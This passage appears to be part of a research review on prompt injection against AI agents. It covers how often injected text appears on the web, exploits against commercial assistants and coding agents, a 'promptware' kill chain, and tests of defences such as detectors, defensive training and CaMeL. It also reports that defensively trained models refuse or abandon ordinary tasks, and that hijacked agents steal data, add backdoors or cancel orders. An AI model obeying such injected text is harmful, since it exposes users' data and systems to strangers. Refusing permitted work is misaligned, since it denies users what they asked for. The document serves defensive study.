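Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a much steeper increase. Detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all prompts the company observed. The company interprets this as a rise in indirect injection, because text from documents and tool results tends to be longer than what people type. That is plausible, but a change in the company's customers or its detector could also have raised the figure.

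| Source | What it counted | Number found | Share judged malicious | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Injections in about half of one monthly crawl, plus targeted searches | 15,387 | 1.0% injected commands, 0.1% attempted data theft | Not measured |
| Google | Injections in several monthly crawls | Not given | Not given | Malicious ones up 32% in three months |
| Unit 42 | Injections in the company's own data | Not given | 14.2% data destruction, 9.5% evading moderation | Not measured |
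| Sewani | Pages selected from matches for four phrases | 10 | All ten | Not measured |
| Check Point Research | Longer malicious prompts among all prompts observed | Not given | Nearly 1% of prompts in May 2026 | Up about fivefold in two months |

The figures can't be combined into one estimate because some are counts of pages, some of injections and some of prompts. Many injections are old. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. They found an injection in 66% of the copies from a year before and 93% of those from three months before.

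### How often models obey this text

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections they had collected work. They chose 100 different injections and had 13 models summarise the pages containing them, giving each model each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

Models obeyed the injections far more often when they received only the page's plain text (3.9% of the time) than when they received its HTML code (1.1%) or the server's full response (0.2%). Plain text leaves out the code that shows a passage is hidden. The rate for full responses is low partly because the input was too long for the model to process in about a quarter of those runs. Small models were the most vulnerable, obeying 8.0% of the time on plain text. Commercial models such as GPT obeyed in 5 of 800 runs across all formats. In six runs, a model identified the injection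 and still followed it.

Ordinary site owners usually fail to hijack AIs that read their pages, but these rates are for text that mostly asks for something silly and a model that can only write a summary. An agent with tools might behave differently, and a serious attacker would improve the text before using it.

### Flaws demonstrated in commercial products

Attacks tailored to a particular product have worked much better. They typically depend on several weaknesses, of which the model's obedience is only one.

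EchoLeak, which researchers disclosed in June 2025, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. Anyone could start the attack by sending the user an email containing instructions. Copilot's retrieval system automatically placed the email in the same context as the user's private data. The model followed the instructions, and the software let the data out without the user clicking anything. The attack combined the three conditions known as the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

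ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's agent platform Agentforce, closely resembles the telecom operator's problem with tickets. A stranger enters an instruction in a form on a company's public website, and the text goes into the company's customer database. When the agent later retrieves the entry, it follows the instruction and sends out customer data. Salesforce restricted where data could go, but according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), the list of approved destinations included a domain whose registration had expired, which an attacker could buy for $5. An outbound filter therefore needs maintenance, because an approved domain can change owners.

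Coding agents are attractive targets because they can run commands and often have access to passwords and keys. In 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits showed that an injected GitHub issue could make GitHub Copilot add a backdoor (a hidden way in for an attacker) that passed human code review. The backdoor would expose everyone who installed the software, not just the agent's owner. Trials with Claude Code by veganmosfet showed that coding agents were still vulnerable in 2026.

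A related attack in January 2026 used a skill file to make Claude Cowork send out a user's files. Agents are supposed to obey their skill files, so even perfectly separating instructions from data wouldn't prevent this attack. The mistake happens earlier, when a user or a piece of software accepts a skill file from a stranger.

An attack can last longer if it is saved in an assistant's long-term memory, the store of notes it consults in later conversations. In October 2024, a web page could make ChatGPT save an instruction to check certain GitHub issues repeatedly for new orders. The attacker could then change what the assistant did by editing those issues, even though the user had visited the page only once. This worked because ChatGPT let a web page write to memory and then treated the saved text as the user's own. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four more recent attacks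 on agents, including a poisoned memory, that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026.

Another of the four targeted Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act in a user's browser. The extension waits for a click before starting one of nine built-in tasks, but the security company Manifold found that it did not check whether the click came from a person. Any other extension could forge a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, nothing on the screen would show that this was happening.

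In this attack, Claude performs a task its own developer wrote, so there is no injected text. An operator who treats every attack on an agent as prompt injection would miss such a flaw, and no improvement to the model would fix it. However, the attacker must first get the victim to install a hostile extension, which is much harder than sending an email.

### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues argue that "prompt injection" has become too narrow a name for such attacks, and propose "promptware", meaning malicious software made of prompts. They describe how it works by adapting the kill chain, a model that security engineers use to break an intrusion into stages so that defenders can try to stop it at each one. Their version has seven stages, which an attack can skip or combine. The table shows how many of the 36 cases they analysed include each stage.

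| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Injected text enters the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its training or instructions should prevent | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text makes the model find out which data and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The injected text survives beyond a single use | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker can send new instructions later | 2 |
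| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Action on objective | The attacker achieves the goal, such as stealing data | 36 |

The main evidence for the argument is that at least 21 of the 36 attacks have four or more stages (the paper's own list of cases gives 22). None has more than five.

This is weaker evidence of multi-stage campaigns than it sounds. Any successful attack has at least two stages by definition, because the text has to get in and do something. An email waiting in an inbox also counts as persistence if an assistant might retrieve it. EchoLeak therefore counts as four stages, for the arrival of an email, its storage, its automatic mixing with private data, and the theft, although the attacker only had to send the email. Even if persistence required more than waiting in a mailbox or document store, 17 attacks would still have four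 or more stages.

Brodt and colleagues also argue that attacks have become more elaborate. The average number of stages per attack rose from 2.7 in 2023, a figure based on three cases, to 3.75 in 2024, but only to 3.95 in 2025 and early 2026. Most of the increase happened as products acquired memory, access to email and the ability to run code, which gave researchers more stages to demonstrate. Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent cases, and elaborate attacks are more likely to become prominent.

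The stages that would best distinguish a campaign from a single trick are the rarest. Only the ChatGPT memory attack and a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot gave the attacker continuing control through prompts alone. In several other cases, an injection made the agent run a program, and ordinary malware carried out the rest of the attack. The difference matters in practice because defenders already have tools for finding malware.

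The 22 longer attacks all appear to be demonstrations by researchers. They show that promptware is possible in real products, but not that criminals are running such campaigns. The framework is useful because it shows that defenders can also stop an attack at stages other than the injection.

### Attacks with confirmed victims

Someone outside research took money in only one of the 36 cases. In November 2024, a person posing as an administrator persuaded Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. Freysa was a public game in which players paid for each attempt to persuade the agent to release its money, and the players' payments funded the $47,000 prize. Brodt and colleagues call this the first real financial impact of promptware. However, the winner typed directly to the agent, so we can learn little from the case about the risk from web pages and emails.

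Two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on live websites in 2026 look more like criminal use. In one, according to SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments*, the attackers built a site with documentation for a fake Python library and filled it with keywords so that it would appear in search results. An agent looking for help with a programming problem might open the site and read a hidden instruction to make a small cryptocurrency payment. The other campaign promoted a site that imitated the cryptocurrency platform DeBank.

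These sites have a clear criminal purpose, unlike most injected text on the web, but it is less clear whether anyone lost money. SC Media reports that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the 0.0012 ether that the site requested. Those payments could have been unrelated to the site. Zscaler tested an agent with payment tools against the site, using several models, but only in a sandbox.

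OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, nevertheless attributes "financial losses" to the two campaigns. The summary is labelled as AI-generated, and the wallet evidence doesn't support it. Anyone counting incidents from such a database would include this one as a completed theft.

In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a similar case, a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 hidden injections, all meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. The author hid and disguised the text in many different ways, so this was clearly more than a joke. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a working advertisement checker.

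There is good evidence that criminals have tried prompt injection and that researchers can make it work in major products, but much weaker evidence that criminals have profited from it.

### Why the public record is incomplete

Successful attacks may be much more common than confirmed ones, because victims can easily miss an attack. Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects that the payment scam asked for only a few dollars to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. An owner who noticed the charge might take it for an ordinary mistake by the agent. Data theft is even harder to spot, since the owner still has the original.

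An investigation may not find the cause either. If an injected ticket made the telecom operator's agent restart the billing server, nobody could connect the command to the ticket unless the operator had kept everything the agent read. A web page is less reliable evidence than a ticket because its author can delete the injected text afterwards. In January 2026, three months after the crawl, Khodayari and colleagues found that about a third of the injections in pages' HTML elements had disappeared.

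Searches of the web miss the most capable attackers for a different reason. They look for known phrases, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, which skilled attackers don't need. Pasquini and colleagues' successful attacks on operations agents contained a false diagnosis and no orders. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of injections directly override the model's task, partly because they searched for phrases that do so. A site can also show its injection only to AI agents and send a harmless page to everyone else, including researchers' crawlers. The surveys therefore probably make injected text look cruder than it is, and their counts are a lower limit on how much of it exists.

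Security researchers give software flaws public identifiers called CVE numbers, which let operators look up whether a product has a known problem. For example, CVE-2025-53773 covers a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let an injection run commands on a programmer's computer. But these numbers don't provide a full record of injection attacks. Each one is assigned to a flaw in a particular product, and a scam page aimed at any agent that reads it isn't tied to such a flaw. CVE numbers also don't record whether anyone used a flaw against a victim.

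Commercial interests distort the record in both directions. Companies that sell protection benefit from alarming numbers, and their advertising goes further than their research. Check Point's researchers wrote about longer prompts and only suggested a link to indirect injection, but *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, a promotional page for the same report, has the headline "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months". Forcepoint likewise advertises Sewani's ten pages as "working attacks", although Sewani showed no agent obeying any of them. A company whose agent has leaked customer data has the opposite incentive, and may describe the leak as a general data breach or, where the law allows, not report it.

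## Tests of defences in the model and at its input

The public record doesn't show how often attackers succeed, so operators have to judge defences mainly by laboratory tests. Within the model or at its input, developers can mark untrusted text so that the model recognises it, run a detector over it, or train the model to ignore instructions in it. Many of these defences have done very well in static tests and then failed in adaptive ones.

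Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran the broadest adaptive test, on ten published defences against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking. In their main attack on agents, a language model proposed several injections, software tried each one on the defended agent, and a second model scored the results from 1 to 10. The first model then improved on the best attempts, for up to 800 attempts in total. Against some defences, they instead trained an attacking model with reinforcement learning. Attacks on most of the twelve defences succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

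The researchers gave the attacker plenty of computing power and feedback after every attempt, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. As with Shade, the results apply more to an attacker who can practise on a copy of the agent than to a stranger who files one ticket.

A failed automated search doesn't prove a defence safe either. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

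### Marking untrusted text

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to mark a document. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after it. Datamarking replaces every space in it with a special character. Encoding rewrites it in a code such as base64, which turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols. In each case, the developer explains the marking in the model's instructions and tells the model not to obey anything inside the marked text.

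The first tests used 1,000 documents with an injected instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference, and adding delimiters roughly halved the success rate. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to zero. Datamarking had no measurable effect on four ordinary language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at them because it often decoded the text wrongly, but GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

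This was a static test with a crude attack. Hines and colleagues warned that an attacker who learned the developer's instructions could insert matching delimiters. In the adaptive test by Nasr and colleagues, spotlighting gave Gemini 2.5 Pro almost no protection. The search found a working injection in 99% of scenarios with spotlighting and 100% without it, and spotlighting raised the typical number of attempts only from 13 to 14. Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, lowered the success rate only to 95%.

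One successful injection against sandwiching presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, which doesn't help much here because the model treats the harmful action as part of that task.

GPT-5 Mini was a partial exception. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and 47% with spotlighting. Some of this difference may be chance, because results vary a lot between runs, but it is large enough that spotlighting may help some models.

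Marking can also fail to help. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, tested six simple defences with nine open-weight models in a simulated bank. Attacks hijacked Qwen3-14B in 81.9% of 576 scenarios without a defence, and about one percentage point more often with sandwiching. Sandwiching didn't help, but the difference of about six scenarios is too small to show that it does harm.

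The position of a warning seems to matter. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at Google DeepMind in which an attacker tried to steal a passport number through a calendar entry. The attacker used TAP, in which a language model writes variations of promising injections and drops the weak ones. TAP succeeded in every test conversation against an undefended Gemini 2.0. When the developer's software added a warning after the untrusted text not to reveal private information, a version of TAP adapted to this defence succeeded in only 10.8% of conversations. Explanations and examples of injection placed before the untrusted text helped much less. However, the warning forbade exactly what this attacker wanted, so it might not prevent a different attack, such as one that causes a harmful restart. It could also stop users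 from deliberately sharing their own data.

### Detectors

A typical detector is a small language model fine-tuned on harmless text and known attacks. It scores each document or tool result, and the surrounding software removes the text or stops the task if the score is too high. Detectors are popular because an operator can add one without changing the main model.

The table gives results from Nasr and colleagues for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo. The static test used one fixed attack template. The adaptive column gives the share of scenarios in which the search found a working injection within 800 attempts.

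| Defence | User tasks completed | Static attack success rate | Scenarios broken by adaptive search | Typical attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 57.7% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it the agent completed little more than half as many tasks as without it. Some of its resistance may come simply from flagging so much, so an operator who made it less sensitive might lose that protection. PromptGuard hardly interfered with users' tasks but did little to stop attacks.

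Successful injections often did not look like attacks. One presented deleting a file as a company rule about rescheduling meetings. A detector that flagged such text would also flag many genuine office messages.

Unlike the other detectors in the table, MELON runs the agent a second time on the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a request to summarise them. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from injected text. An attacker who knows about this can write an injection that applies only when the task is not a summary.

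Unusual wording is an even weaker sign of attack. Shi and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They set it to flag 1% of harmless documents, and their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Such a filter can catch the strings of random tokens that some optimisation methods produce, but TAP produces normal sentences.

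Attackers can improve their attacks without a long search. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand so that the harmful request looked like part of a normal workflow and took effect several steps later. They kept the attacker's goal, the position of the injected text and the targeted tool the same. Of the 48 attacks, the number that succeeded rose from 7 to 16 against the guardrail PIGuard and from 4 to 26 against another guardrail, TSGuard.

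Detectors that read the model's internal activity may be harder to fool by changing an attack's wording. Zhu and colleagues found that hijacked agents obeyed the injected instructions almost at once but were unusually uncertain about their next tokens. A detector that read the model's internal state just before a tool call identified hijacking with high accuracy, though the study tested only four fixed kinds of attack. Anthropic's probes lowered attack success rates but did not stop an attacker who had 200 attempts at each scenario.

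### Rare attacks and false alarms

False alarms are an even bigger problem for injection detectors than for traffic classifiers, because injections are so rare. Suppose an agent reads a million documents, of which 10 contain an injection, which is close to the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. If the detector catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, it produces

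0.9 × 10 = 9 true alerts

0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 false alerts

Fewer than one alert in 1,000 is real. In general, the share of real alerts is

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the share of documents with an injection, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Improving d barely helps. A detector that caught all ten injections would still bury them among 10,000 false alerts. To make half the alerts real, the developer would have to reduce f from 1% to about 0.0009%, or one harmless document in 111,000.

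The operator also has to decide what to do with the alerts, although neither discarding nor reviewing the flagged documents stops the tenth injection, which the software missed. If the software discards every flagged document, the agent loses 10,000 harmless ones to stop nine attacks. If a member of staff spends one minute on each alert, the review takes about 167 hours, and the reviewer may well stop paying attention before the end.

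A second detector could check the flagged documents. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 100 false alerts and eight real ones would remain. But detectors trained on similar data tend to misclassify the same documents, and Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks also got past combinations of detectors.

Detectors are more useful to operators whom attackers often target, because a larger share of the alerts are real. They are also more useful where a false alarm does little harm, for example if it only makes the agent ask for confirmation before its next tool call. Detectors can stop careless attackers, who probably wrote most of the injections found on the web.

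### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can instead try to remove the weakness from the model itself. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritise some sources of instructions over others. To teach the model when to obey a lower-ranking source, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. They trained it to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result.

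In tests by Wallace and colleagues, robustness improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack they had left out of the training data. The model also began to refuse some harmless requests that resembled attacks. The researchers expected powerful attacks to keep working.

A later version of the idea, in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), uses a more precise rule. The rule starts with all possible responses and goes through the sources of instructions from the highest rank to the lowest. Each instruction removes the responses that break it, unless that would leave none, in which case the model should ignore the instruction.

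This rule handles contradictions well, but many injections don't contradict anything. For example, restarting the telecom operator's billing server is compatible with diagnosing a fault. Applied literally, the rule would let the model follow an instruction in a ticket to restart the server, unless a higher-ranking instruction had ruled out taking orders from tickets. Ignoring every instruction in a tool result, as Wallace and colleagues did, prevents this but also excludes legitimate requests.

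A model trained to give more influence to text with certain labels depends on the surrounding software to apply those labels correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that text the software wrongly places in a privileged role also gains this influence, and therefore treats correct labelling as a security requirement.

### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ and SecAlign train the model to separate one trusted instruction from untrusted data. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), both mark the boundary with special delimiters and filter these delimiters out of incoming data. The paper also presents new attacks on such defences.

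StruQ trains the model on documents with injections and rewards only the correct response. If x is the input and g is the good response, which carries out the user's instruction, the loss is

−log p(g | x)

where p is the probability the model gives to the response. In a classifier with two labels, making the right label more likely automatically makes the wrong one less likely. A language model can write countless different responses, so the good response can become more likely without the bad one becoming much less so.

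Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore train on pairs of responses. They add a bad response b, which carries out the injected instruction, and use a method called direct preference optimisation. Its loss is

−log σ( β × [ log(p(g | x) / p₀(g | x)) − log(p(b | x) / p₀(b | x)) ] )

Here p₀ is the model before this training, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The expression in square brackets starts at zero. If training doubles the probability of the good response and cuts the probability of the bad one to a tenth of what it was, the expression rises to log 20, or about 3, and the loss falls.

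Hand-written injections never worked against the SecAlign models. Attacks that used the model's parameters to optimise the injection mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, whereas one of them had succeeded more than half the time against StruQ. Chen and colleagues trained only on simple hand-written attacks, so the low success rates of the optimised attacks were an encouraging sign that the defence would generalise.

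Defensive training did not generalise far enough. Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ in every case they tested, mostly by imitating messages from the system. They also attacked Meta-SecAlign, a larger successor to SecAlign based on Llama 3.3 70B. AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against this model, but the researchers' search succeeded in 96% of scenarios. It typically needed 37 attempts, compared with 14 against the ordinary Llama model, so training did make the attack harder.

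Shi and colleagues at Google used automated attacks to create thousands of successful injections, paired them with safe responses, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. Attacks that had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 worked 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. But when the researchers ran TAP against the new model, it succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario, which used a tool they had kept out of the training data. In an email scenario, which used a tool from the training data, TAP's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%.

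In this case, combining the training with the warning worked better than either alone. With the warning placed after the untrusted text, Gemini 2.5's rate in the calendar scenario fell to 6.2%. This result is also limited by how narrow the warning was.

### Attackers that improve during training

Several developers now train language models much as others train robust image classifiers, with fresh attacks on the current model at each step.

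For IH-Challenge, Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini against an attacking model, which tested its messages on the current version and revised them before each training step. They chose simple tasks whose results a short program could check, so GPT-5 Mini couldn't earn rewards by fooling a grading model. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who could adapt their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so nearly 12% of the attacks still worked.

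In that experiment, the attacking model never changed. OpenAI went further by training an attacking model, GPT-Red, through self-play. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, such as a successful injection. Several defending models earn rewards when they resist the attack and complete their original tasks. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest post-training runs.

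In a copy of the competition by Dziemian and colleagues, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human participants managed 13%. These scenarios were not part of GPT-Red's training. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts behind each result, and more attempts would raise either figure.

GPT-Red could also attack a real system without knowing exactly how it worked. An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the live agent and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

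OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 Sol, its latest model at the time, on attacks generated by GPT-Red. The model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This is a great improvement, but the test used the same attacker that supplied the training data. The figure also excludes indirect injections, for which OpenAI reports more than 97% accuracy on several of its benchmarks. An average over many attacks can also hide a weakness to one type. Direct attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and the only figure given for GPT-5.6 Sol is below 10%.

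A different attacker might also do much better, as Gray Swan's improved version of Shade did against Claude Opus 5. Researchers would need to test GPT-5.6 Sol with a similarly strong attacker that had no part in its training to know how well that training generalises.

### More attacks or more kinds of attack

A large collection of successful attacks can be less useful for training than it looks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks with the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and produced 4,282.

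The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each of the two collections, then tested both copies with three other attacks on 40 new tasks. Under whichever attack worked best, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked in 47.5% of the tasks and the other copy in 27.5%.

Those percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. The larger collection also gave worse protection in two of the three other comparisons, which used a different model, a different training method or both. But those differences were only one or two tasks in either direction. The experiment shows that more attacks don't guarantee better protection, but it is only weak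 evidence that they usually make protection worse.

He and colleagues think the cause is repetition. An automated attacker that finds a good trick, such as announcing that the user's task is already finished, can keep earning rewards by reusing it across tasks. Both attackers had incentives to vary their injections, but these were based on differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

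PIPETTE rewards new methods instead. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, and the software builds a catalogue of these methods. The attacker receives an extra reward equal to

1 − (how well the catalogue explains the injection)

but only if the injection works. On a scale from 0 to 1, an injection that the catalogue fully explains earns nothing extra, and an entirely new one earns a full point. This produced 8,299 injections against Qwen3-4B and better protection than either of the other collections. The collection was also larger, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

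The complete PIPETTE method also changes how the defending model learns. Two adaptive attacks, with about 250 attempts per task, hijacked models trained this way in 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks. The most vulnerable model, GPT-OSS-20B, had been hijacked in 92.5% of tasks before this training.

These results again depend on the strength of the attacker. In the same tests, a version of Meta-SecAlign based on Llama 3.1 8B was hijacked in at most 12.5% of tasks, whereas Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against the 70B version. The two studies used different models and tasks, but also different attackers. In the tests by He and colleagues, a model with 4 billion parameters wrote the injections, while Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and allowed up to 800 attempts. PIPETTE's 10% could rise considerably against the stronger attacker.

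### Refused and abandoned tasks

A model can avoid every injection by refusing to do anything, so a low attack success rate means little unless the agent still completes its tasks. The standard training methods that He and colleagues tried made models complete substantially fewer tasks even when there was no attack. Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of these tasks before training and between 49.5% and 60.8% afterwards. Llama 3.1 8B's completion rate fell from 40.2% to as little as 15.5%.

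They suspect that the models learned to stop whenever a tool result contained text phrased as an order. Rewards for a whole task can encourage this, because an agent that resists the injection but gives up gets the same score as one that obeys it. The score doesn't show which mistake the model made or where.

PIPETTE gives feedback on individual tokens. It calculates how likely each token would be with an instruction to ignore the injection and with an instruction to obey it. Tokens that are more likely with the first instruction earn a higher reward. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.9% of ordinary tasks and Llama 3.1 8B completed 41.2%, both slightly more than before.

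In CODEL, Yang and colleagues address the same problem by scoring safety and progress separately. An agent gains 2 points for refusing an injection and loses 8 for obeying it. It also gains 1.2 points for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting a step, so refusing and then giving up produces a net loss. The researchers trained the attacker's search and the defender in turn. The average attack success rate fell from 36.4% to 4.2%, and the agent completed 77.9% of tasks when there was no attack.

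Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as a request for a password that the developer had declared public, and counted refusals as failures. The model's score on these requests rose from 79% to 100%. However, its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, on ordinary chat questions fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of users' preferences fell from 46% to 40%. OpenAI reports no loss of ability in GPT-5.6 Sol and says it tested for excessive refusals, but gives no figures.

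Detectors can reduce the number of tasks a model completes, and the effect depends heavily on how the operator sets them up. PIGuard nearly halved the number of tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed in one study, but in tests by He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks with PIGuard than without it.

The harm to users' tasks was clearer during an attack. Against injections that imitated the markers of a chat template, PromptGuard reduced Qwen3-4B's hijacking rate from 46.2% to 0.2%, but the agent completed only 16.2% of users' tasks, compared with 31.9% without the detector. When PromptGuard finds an injection, it discards the whole tool result, including the information the agent needs. If the telecom operator used it this way, a customer who couldn't make the agent restart the billing server could still stop it from reading a log by getting one suspicious line into the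 log.

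## Tests of defences in the surrounding system

An operator can also assume that some injections will fool the model, and use the software around it to limit the damage. This software only has to decide which tool calls to allow. That is easier than recognising an attack, because a tool call has a name and a few arguments, while an attacker can word an injection in endless ways.

### CaMeL step by step

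CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which the model that has tools never reads untrusted text and leaves that to a second model without tools. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL's planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs information from an email or a ticket, it calls the reading model and stores the answer in a variable.

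Suppose an engineer asks the telecom operator's agent why the customer who filed ticket 4102 has a slow connection. The planning model might write:

```
ticket  = read_ticket(4102)
service = ask_reader("Which service is slow?", ticket)
logs    = search_logs(service)
cause   = ask_reader("What is the likely cause?", ticket, logs)
send_report(engineer, cause)
```

The ticket contains the fake staff note with the request to restart the billing server. The planning model never receives this text, and the reading model can only return text for the variables "service" and "cause", even if the note misleads it completely. No line of the program restarts anything, so the attack fails however the attacker words the ticket.

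An attacker can still change the values that the program uses, so CaMeL labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter passes the call and its labels to a policy, a short function that returns "allow" or "deny". Suppose the program's last line sent the cause to the customer, and the ticket contained an instruction for the reading model to include other customers' addresses from the logs. The policy would block that reply, and also a legitimate one, because both would be based partly on logs that only staff may read.

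Much of CaMeL's protection comes from its policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs of CaMeL with the policies turned off, in which 138 of 141 injections of one type succeeded against an agent using the model MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

### What CaMeL lets through

A false statement can still succeed if it doesn't require the agent to change its plan. Suppose an attacker writes in the ticket that the slowdown began with the latest software update and that going back to the previous version fixes it. The reading model repeats this as the likely cause, and the interpreter sends it to the engineer. The policy allows the report because the engineer may read both the ticket and the logs. CaMeL would prevent the agent from carrying out the fix itself, but if the engineer believes the report, the operator may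 reinstall a version with known security holes. False diagnoses of this kind misled the agents in Pasquini and colleagues' tests.

Information can also leak through a program's decisions. For example, a program might ask the reading model a yes-or-no question about a private note, then send an outsider 1 for yes or 0 for no. Labels that follow only the data mark both numbers as public because the planning model wrote them, but the outsider still learns the answer. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses a similar example to show that such labels can't protect every plan. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL's interpreter can miss such dependencies and may leave a value labelled as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it.

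Some requests give a document control over the agent's actions. One AgentDojo task is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In the runs without policies, the planning model wrote a program that had an instruction for each tool and let the file choose among them. This recreated the weakness that CaMeL was designed to remove, and two injections succeeded. *The LLMbda Calculus* treats such tasks as a limit shared by all defences that track information flow, because four independently developed systems had trouble with the same few cases.

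### Information-flow labels in FIDES

A complete plan is hard to write in advance when each step depends on what the agent finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, in which the planning model chooses one step at a time.

Every piece of data has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. If the agent combines x and y, only people who may read both can read the result:

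readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Chen may read a log, and Ben, Chen and a customer may read a ticket, only Ben and Chen may read a summary of the log and the ticket.

FIDES enforces two main rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a looser version that requires only one of the two. A user could then deliberately share a private file with an outsider, but a stranger's email could not make the agent do so.

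The first rule is very restrictive for an ordinary agent, because reading one ticket makes the whole context untrusted. In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the rules reduced a basic agent's completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks.

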